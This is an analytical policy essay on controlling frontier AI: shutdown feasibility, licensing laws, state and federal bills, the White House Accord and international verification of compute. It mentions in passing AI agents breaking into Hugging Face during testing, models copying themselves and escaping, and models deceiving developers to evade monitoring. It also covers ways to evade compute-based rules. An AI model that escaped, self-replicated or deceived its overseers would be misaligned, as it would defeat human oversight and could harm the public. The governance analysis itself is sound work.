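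Suppose a model runs at 1,000 sites and the shutdown order has a 99.9% chance of working at each, independently. The chance that it works everywhere is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, and on average one site stays on. To have a 95% chance of stopping every copy, the operator would need a failure rate of no more than about one in 19,500 at each site. If one surviving copy can reproduce and the number of copies doubles every day, there will be more than 1,000 again after ten days.

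Trains have used a partial answer to this since the nineteenth century. In an air brake, pressure in a pipe holds the brakes off, so the train stops if the pipe breaks. A company could similarly give each copy of a model a permit that expires after an hour, and stop renewing the permits in an emergency. A site that lost contact with the company would also shut down, because its permits would expire. This works only if the model cannot forge a permit or remove the program that checks it. It also would not stop copies run by someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights, because that person can delete the check.

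People must also be willing to use the kill switch. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the agents on 27 June and decided that there was no need. That was a test, which they could easily have repeated the next day. If hospitals, banks and power companies come to rely on a model, stopping every copy could itself do serious harm, and whoever has to decide will want to be very sure first. Customers would need a replacement ready, such as an older model or staff who still know how to do the work, and they would have to pay for it even in years when nothing goes wrong.

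## Licences and national law

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license powerful AI models and could revoke those licences. Such an agency could decide when a company must stop, a decision the Seoul commitments leave to the company. According to The Decoder, Senator Dick Durbin said he could not remember when companies had last pleaded with Congress to regulate them.

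Altman's written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, proposed licensing or registration for the "development and release" of models above a threshold of capabilities. An OpenAI research scientist had suggested a regulator for this the month before. Altman's proposal addressed loss of control from the start, because he also wanted safety standards. His example was a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild", according to the transcript in HYGO News' *Samuel Altman, CEO, OpenAI (ChatGPT) on AI regulations, Senate Hearing*.

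Other companies disagreed about licensing. At the hearing, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked for "precision regulation" of AI at the point of risk. Nine days later, Microsoft proposed licences for both highly capable models and the data centres that run them. That June, Google told the government that it would rather spread the work of regulating AI among existing agencies.

### What a licence can stop

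A licensing law forbids an activity until a regulator permits it. Under most other laws, a company can go ahead, and the authorities then respond to what it does.

| Kind of law | What the company must do | Could it stop a dangerous training run? |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to develop | Get permission before training | Yes |
| Licence to release | Get permission before offering the model to the public | No |
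| Transparency duty | Publish its safety plans and report incidents | Only if publicity makes the company stop |
| Compulsory audit | Let outsiders check its controls | Only if the audit comes early and a regulator can act on it |
| Liability | Pay for the harm it causes | Only if the fear of paying makes the company stop |

The first two rows differ in the stage they cover. Altman's written testimony covered development, but the law firm Pillsbury describes the witnesses' proposal as a certificate of safety before deployment. A licence to release, like a promise not to release, doesn't cover what a model does before release, so it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

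Licensing the development of a model is difficult because the regulator must decide before the model exists. Altman said the agency could set stricter requirements for larger models or set thresholds for particular capabilities, such as manipulating people. He thought capability thresholds would work better.

Size is easier to measure in advance. For an ordinary language model, a common estimate is

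Training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations. Several American bills use that number as their threshold, and a company can calculate whether it will cross it before training begins. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the amount needed falls to a third of its previous level each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and it will fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. Capability thresholds avoid this problem, but nobody can test a model's capabilities before training has begun. A workable licensing system would probably use a computation threshold to decide which models need a licence, then require capability tests at intervals during training.

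Liability works better for ordinary accidents than for loss of control. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the risk. Also, if people permanently lose control of a system, there may be no court left able to award damages.

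Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report, and some way of enforcing both, possibly a licence. The paper also warns that such regulation could protect the companies that are already ahead.

### The EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047

Eight days after he testified in support of regulation, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave. That June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use a model for a risky purpose. This approach is sensible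 for software that screens job applicants, but much less so for loss of control, which can begin in the developer's own data centre before the model has any customers.

The final Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

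California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the training and every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people controlled.

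The bill was milder than the licence Altman had described, because no official would have had to approve a training run. These were the companies' positions:

| Company | Position on SB 1047 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Such rules should be federal, and the bill could drive engineers out of California |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes in July 2024; wrote in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs | The amendments removed a planned new agency and limited penalties before any harm had occurred |
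| Google | Opposed | It would make California a bad place to develop AI |
| Meta | Opposed | It would discourage developers from publishing open models |
| Microsoft | Took no prominent position of its own | |

Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI.

Many employees also disagreed with their companies. In September 2024 more than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign SB 1047. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could test for them. Their examples were biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so the letter is better evidence of what staff thought about misuse than about loss of control. In a separate letter, two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation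 but opposed it once there was a real bill.

That is a fair point about this bill, but a company can want regulation and still think a particular law is bad. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

### Altman's second testimony and the fight over state laws

When Altman returned to the Senate in May 2025, he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). The Washington Post reported him saying that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, such as progress in China. But an agency that can withhold a licence can slow a company down, so he had given up the central feature of his 2023 proposal.

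By then the main dispute was about pre-emption, where a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI and Google had asked the White House for it in March 2025. That summer the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate for a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times and asked for a national transparency standard instead.

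On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). None of these efforts has produced a statute that pre-empts state laws. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced the Act before any court had ruled. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version had lost many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

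At a Washington panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules are hardest on small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal in Congress that would block state rules for three years. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Both have a point. Fifty state definitions of a frontier model would be a nuisance, but a weak national law that overrode stronger state ones could leave the public with less protection than it has now.

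AI companies, their executives and investors have committed large sums to political campaigns over AI regulation. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns for national rules in place of differing state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Meta set up its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he gave his own money, not the company's. In September 2026 OpenAI listed the RAISE Act among the laws it had supported.

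### SB 53 and the later state laws

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. It does not include a shutdown duty or require audits.

Unlike a licence to release a model, SB 53 nevertheless requires a company's framework to cover the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Reportable incidents include some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The state may therefore learn of a problem before a product exists, but the law gives it no power to halt training. The fine is at most $1 million per violation. Since the main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue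 above $500 million, that is no more than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to him in August 2025, asking that California accept compliance with the EU code or an agreement with a federal agency in place of the state's own requirements. A year later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, named SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as laws the company had supported. That is a generous description of its position on SB 53, since OpenAI had asked for alternatives to the state's requirements.

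### Amodei's comparison with aircraft

Anthropic supported all three laws too, but by June 2026 Amodei no longer thought transparency was enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that the government should treat frontier models like aircraft, which must pass Federal Aviation Administration tests before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's deployment. The testers could be a federal agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

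Amodei's support for letting the government block a model before release was a marked change. In July 2024 Anthropic had objected to SB 1047 partly because the state could have enforced it before any harm occurred. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a law written then might have required the wrong precautions. He says this has happened with Anthropic's own safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the biggest risks are missing. A legislature may need years to make the kind of revision a company can make in a few months.

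That argument supports writing a law that a regulator can update. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because a legislature that needs years to act has to start years before the danger arrives.

The comparison with aircraft is incomplete because a model may do serious damage while its developer is still training or testing it. A test flight endangers the crew and people under the flight path, so it is reasonable to certify an aircraft after building it. Amodei's June proposal let the government block deployment but did not mention stopping a training run. In his essay of 30 November he also asked for a power to halt development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. He accepts that models may one day resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

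OpenAI moved in the same direction in September 2026, when Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities. He wanted the rules to cover only the handful of laboratories at the frontier, and he asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, hoping they would converge on a standard for Congress to adopt. It endorsed four Californian bills that had already passed the legislature, including one to designate independent organisations that can assess AI risks and another to set standards for AI auditors. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four, and he attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities.

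In his post, Lehane says that development should slow or stop when safety falls behind, but he doesn't call for a licence or say who would order this. Microsoft's position in late 2026 was even less specific. VandeHei and Allen report that Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government's own measures have been voluntary. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that lets officials examine the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. According to Newsday (2026), he had postponed an earlier signing because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead. Three months after the order, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked him to publish the still-confidential framework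 for these reviews.

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign.

The text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, asks each company for four layers of control:

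1. Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls.
4. Have an independent committee of the board oversee the work and receive the reports.

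The first layer covers training, which a licence to release would not, and its wording closely fits the Hugging Face break-in. But the Accord sets no threshold at which a company must stop, no deadline and no penalty. It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test the controls, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests.

The Accord is a statement of what the companies believe and intend, not a statute or regulation, so nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The Accord itself says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

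### Lina Khan and the laws that already exist

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission from 2021 to 2025, thinks executives talk as if no laws applied to their work. Product liability law covers dangerous goods, tort law covers negligent or reckless companies, consumer protection law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, and criminal law covers the worst conduct. Several judges have already let lawsuits against AI companies proceed past the first stage. After the Hugging Face break-in and similar cases, Khan wants state and federal officials to hold executives accountable immediately.

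Her argument might give the Accord some force. If a company falsely assured customers that it had the four layers, an official could try to treat that as deception.

Existing law has the advantage of applying now, without a vote in Congress, to small companies as well as large ones. The Hugging Face case also has an identifiable victim and a developer that has admitted its part. But hacking laws usually require intent, and OpenAI did not intend the attack, so a civil claim for negligence looks more promising than a prosecution. Nearly all these laws also apply only after the damage has been done. Khan doesn't claim that they are enough, and she also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing, truly independent supervision and the breakup of the largest AI companies.

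She compares the companies' proposals with Meta's attempts at self-governance from about 2018, which she thinks served mainly to keep regulators away. That criticism fits the Accord well but is less fair to Amodei, who had asked in June for the government to have the power to block models.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of evaluators and audits, but the makers of many small custom models cannot. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $20 million. In 2023, LeCun similarly accused companies of using fears about safety to get rules that would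 shut out open models.

A law can answer Sacks's objection for most start-ups by exempting small developers. Amodei's June proposal applied only above a threshold of computing power, and Lehane's only to a few well-resourced laboratories. The companies paying to comply would be those whose models are most likely to have the capabilities that loss of control requires. An exemption is a less convincing answer for a challenger about to cross the threshold, or for a business that customises another company's frontier model, unless the law makes clear which company is responsible. It could also leave out small models that anyone can download and alter, which worry safety advocates.

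The companies' record fits a preference for national, uniform and not very demanding rules better than it fits a simple plan to crush rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which exempted nearly every start-up. They would have welcomed it if they had mainly wanted a barrier to entry.

Capture can also happen after a law has passed, and a licence is especially vulnerable because the agency would need people who understand frontier models, most of whom work for the companies it would license. For example, the FAA had delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Amodei's option of private evaluators would carry a similar risk if companies could choose and pay their own. A government could reduce the risk by assigning the evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on the whole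 industry.

### What Congress had done by December 2026

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI safety by 2 December 2026. VandeHei and Allen sum up the eleven weeks after Amodei's September call for oversight as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

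The secretary's emergency power could stop a training run. It is more like revoking a licence than granting one, because a company may train until the secretary objects. The secretary would also have to learn of the danger in time, so the power depends heavily on the bill's reporting duties. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs for two months before the Hugging Face break-in without concluding that a catastrophe was imminent, and an official in Washington would have known less.

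Other proposals go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, much as SB 1047 would have.

In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte. With 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would still need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override the veto.

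## An international agency or laboratory for AI

US federal law binds few companies abroad, but an AI system that escaped in one country could reach computers in all the others. AI executives have therefore proposed international bodies since 2023, usually likening them to a well-known organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, CERN is a particle physics laboratory run jointly by European governments, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research. None of these organisations can order a country to stop what it is doing.

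### An inspectorate, a laboratory and a panel

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), six days after Altman asked the Senate to require licences. They thought the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, restrict deployment and set levels of security.

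An inspectorate would address loss of control by keeping developers in every country from proceeding without safeguards it accepts. It could also reduce a cautious company's fear of falling behind a careless one. But it can protect only as well as the safeguards it checks. If no test reveals whether a model is scheming, an inspector can only confirm that the company ran the existing tests.

Hassabis has argued for a joint laboratory. He told the Guardian in October 2023 that he would start with something like the IPCC, eventually wanted a CERN for AI safety, and could imagine an equivalent of the IAEA one day. By 2025 he was talking about a CERN for AGI. A laboratory for safety research would produce methods that companies could adopt or ignore. A laboratory that built AGI could end the race only if the leading companies gave up their own projects. CERN is a poor precedent for such a laboratory,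 because its members kept their national laboratories. Its founding convention also requires it to make its results available, and releasing the weights of a dangerous model would be reckless.

Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, proposed an AI equivalent of the IPCC in the Financial Times in October 2023. The panel would tell governments what AI systems can do and what is likely to come next. It would have no power over any model, so it could help prevent loss of control only by persuading governments to act. Of the three proposals, only this one already exists in some form. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with Yoshua Bengio as co-chair. According to Brookings (2026), the UN panel's first report informed a meeting in Geneva in summer 2026 to which the UN invited all 193 member states.

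Governance researchers at the companies have compared these options in more detail than their chief executives have. Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and colleagues, including Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI* in 2023. They worried that a joint safety laboratory might draw researchers away from the companies that have frontier models, and that those companies might not share the models with it. The laboratory could then leave fewer safety researchers where they can do the most.

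### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Plant operators keep accounts of the material, and inspectors visit to compare the accounts with their own measurements. They calculate how much is missing:

Missing material = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

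Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 320 kg and has 470 kg at the end. Then 10 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, so the operator would have to explain the gap. But a 2% error in measuring the opening stock would produce the same gap. Inspectors therefore also put seals on containers, install cameras and take dust samples that can reveal undeclared work.

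Accounting can't detect a plant that nobody declared. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA sought wider access to undeclared sites, and many countries have agreed to it. The agency can't close a plant itself. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Quartz reports that North Korea joined the agency in 1974 and left in 1994. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, said in 2019 that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections.

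Referral to the Security Council would be even less useful for AI, because the United States and China lead the field and each can veto the Council's decisions. The IAEA also mostly inspects countries that have renounced nuclear weapons, and it did not stop the American and Soviet arsenals from growing. But an AI inspectorate would need to start with the leading countries, whose models are the most likely to have dangerous capabilities. A closer precedent is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites.

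### What inspectors would count

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on enriched uranium and plutonium because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without one or the other, and both are hard to produce. The nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Girish Sastry of OpenAI and colleagues argue that governments could regulate it because large data centres are easy to detect, chips can be counted and withheld, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

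The number of chips that a training run needs is

Chips = total operations / (useful operations per chip per second × seconds)

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations needs about 145,000 chips for 100 days if each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they draw about 200 megawatts. Such a site is hard to hide because it needs a large power supply and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images.

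The comparison with uranium gets weaker when the developer has more time, better methods or somebody else's model:

| What the developer does | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| Trains for 100 days | 145,000 |
| Trains for 100 days with methods that need a third of the computation | 48,000 |
| Trains for two years with the original methods | 20,000 |
| Trains for 100 days with methods that need a ninth of the computation | 16,000 |
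| Runs a copied model with a trillion weights | 8 |

In the last row, the model just fits on a single server, assuming one byte per weight and 141 gigabytes of memory per chip.

A developer could also spread the original run over 100 sites, each with about 1,450 chips and drawing 2 megawatts, much like an ordinary data centre. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model, which used to require very fast connections between all the chips. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind described DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately and communicate about 500 times less often. They tested it on small models, and a secret frontier run would be much harder to coordinate. Still, the method makes it easier to evade a rule that covers only giant data centres.

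The most serious difference between plutonium and a model's weights is that weights can be copied. If someone steals 10 kg of plutonium, inspectors can detect the theft because the plant's stock is 10 kg short. Copying weights leaves the original in place, so inspectors would find nothing missing, whether a thief or the model itself made the copy. An inspectorate that counted only large training runs would also have missed the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they were being tested rather than trained.

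Inspectors could instead measure what models can do. In November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed basing capability limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *i*th of *N* words a probability *p*ᵢ, then

Perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that the measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its figures on its own code, so outsiders can't check them. To measure perplexity independently, an agency would need its own text and software, and access to the model.

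### Ways to verify an agreement

Mauricio Baker and colleagues, again including Brundage, conclude in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that governments could eventually check large-scale AI work in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A government that defeats one method may still be caught by another.

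| Method | What it could reveal | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power records and customs data | Large sites and shipments of chips | Nothing new |
| Whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Secret projects | Protection for those who speak |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | The host country's consent |
| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Software and a secure key on the chip |
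| Network and power monitors | What kind of work the chips are doing | Devices that withstand tampering |
| Security features in chips | What a chip has computed | New or much better protected hardware |

Location checks are the most advanced of the methods that depend on the chip. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for checking a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres from the server. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy.

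*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by Yonadav Shavit, who later worked at OpenAI, proposes a way for inspectors to find out what chips have computed. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. The developer would give inspectors a record of its training runs, and they would repeat small parts of those runs to see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

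Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a country has a million chips and uses 145,000 for a forbidden run, a random sample of 20 has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.855^20) of including at least one chip used in the run. If the run uses 1% of the chips, inspectors need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. But they can sample only the chips they know about, so verification depends heavily on tracking chips from the factory, much as nuclear accounting depends on a complete declaration.

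Baker and colleagues warn that many of these tools have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. In *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that secure on-chip mechanisms would take roughly 18 months to four years to develop. Chips with these mechanisms would then have to spread. If the world's computing power doubles every year, older chips will still provide an eighth of it after three years, which is as much as the whole world has today. For most of this decade, an agreement would have to rely on inspections, intelligence and whistleblowers.

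In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories. They asked for the option of a slowdown, and it is reasonable to build that option before anyone agrees to use it.

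### The agency shrinks as it gets closer

Altman kept making the comparison with the IAEA for years. He told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the world may need a similar body for AI that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June, Altman and Pachocki wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary.

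At a lunch with G7 leaders later that month, however, he asked for a "forum for discussion" that would set standards for testing, according to Capacity. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, compared such a forum to the Financial Stability Board, Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* reports. That board coordinates financial regulators but can't bind its members. In a Financial Times article on 1 July, Altman proposed that the United States lead the forum, which would make AI available to the countries and companies that follow its rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) calls enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre.

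By 30 November Altman and Brockman were proposing shared limits, but without naming an agency or including the inspectors proposed in 2023. Diario TI points out that they gave governments no specific role and did not say who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. A forum is easier to create than an inspection agency, but it could do much less about a company that refused to stop.

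Hassabis also made a more modest proposal in July, for an American standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares it to FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers, and notes that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach.

### Washington and Beijing

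On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. Amodei asked for better verification, international reporting of serious incidents, and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). He also wanted common standards for testing models for loss of control, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. Global cooperation is the third step of Amodei's September plan for a slower pace.

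The American government disagreed. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control", as quoted in LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. At the Council his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing best practices.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. A day later Xi Jinping said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. China had already proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. Its officials clearly like international rules better than Trump's do, but they did not commit China to slowing its own companies in any of these statements. A slowdown at the frontier would also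 help whoever is behind to catch up. Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The suspicion that China would gain is fair if only American companies slow down, and it is the best argument for an agreement that each side can check.

On 25 September the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could keep an AI system's escape from leading to war, though it wouldn't prevent the escape itself. Without a warning, a government whose power grid was attacked by American AI agents might reasonably assume that Washington had sent them. But a government can report only what it knows, and after a delay like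 OpenAI's in the Hugging Face case, the warning might come too late.

### Burnham's Manchester Compact

More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, support a Finland-led declaration that AI must remain under human control and that frontier models need mandatory tests before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reports that the United States, China and Britain have not signed it. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, instead wants Britain to act as an "honest broker" between the powers.

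On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain chairs in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be confident that AI does good. The first guardrail addresses loss of control directly, but it describes a result without specifying how to achieve it.

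Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that they were highly uncertain but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. The institute also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. The institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

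Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call the same day. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right", VandeHei and Allen report. His statement supports the principle that people must control AI, but it doesn't commit Google to admitting an inspector or delaying a model. The compact's deadline is also distant. The G20 leaders meet in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, and Burnham says the world can't wait until then to act.

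### Cooperation and export controls

The same executives have asked Washington to keep China behind in AI. In July 2024 Altman called for "democratic AI" to defeat "authoritarian AI" (Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). In January 2025 Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had made American controls on chip exports even more "existentially important". That March Anthropic asked the government to extend the controls to Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*.

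*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against this position. It claims that if AI is as dangerous as its makers say, competition between great powers is suicidally reckless and cooperation is the only acceptable option. Amodei could repeat his argument that a lead allows time for safety work, and add that democracies can bargain better from a position of strength.

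Export controls and international inspection can be compatible for a while. The controls keep chips scarce and give governments a reason to track them, which inspectors would also need. But they also push China to make its own chips, and foreign inspectors would find factories outside the American supply chain the hardest to count. The conflict between the controls and inspection therefore gets worse the longer the controls last.

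Under the nuclear treaty, countries that accepted inspections got help with civilian nuclear power. Altman's forum similarly offers access to AI in return for following the rules. Export controls could work that way too if the US government said what China would have to accept before it could buy more chips. Without such an offer, the controls give China little reason to let inspectors in.

According to Fortune (2025), Google asked in March 2025 for an international norm under which only a company's home government could evaluate its models in depth. That request fits even less well with an inspectorate. Google has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, but if every country followed the norm, China and the United States would each certify only their own companies' models and learn little about the other's.

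### Delay, concentrated power and convenient distance

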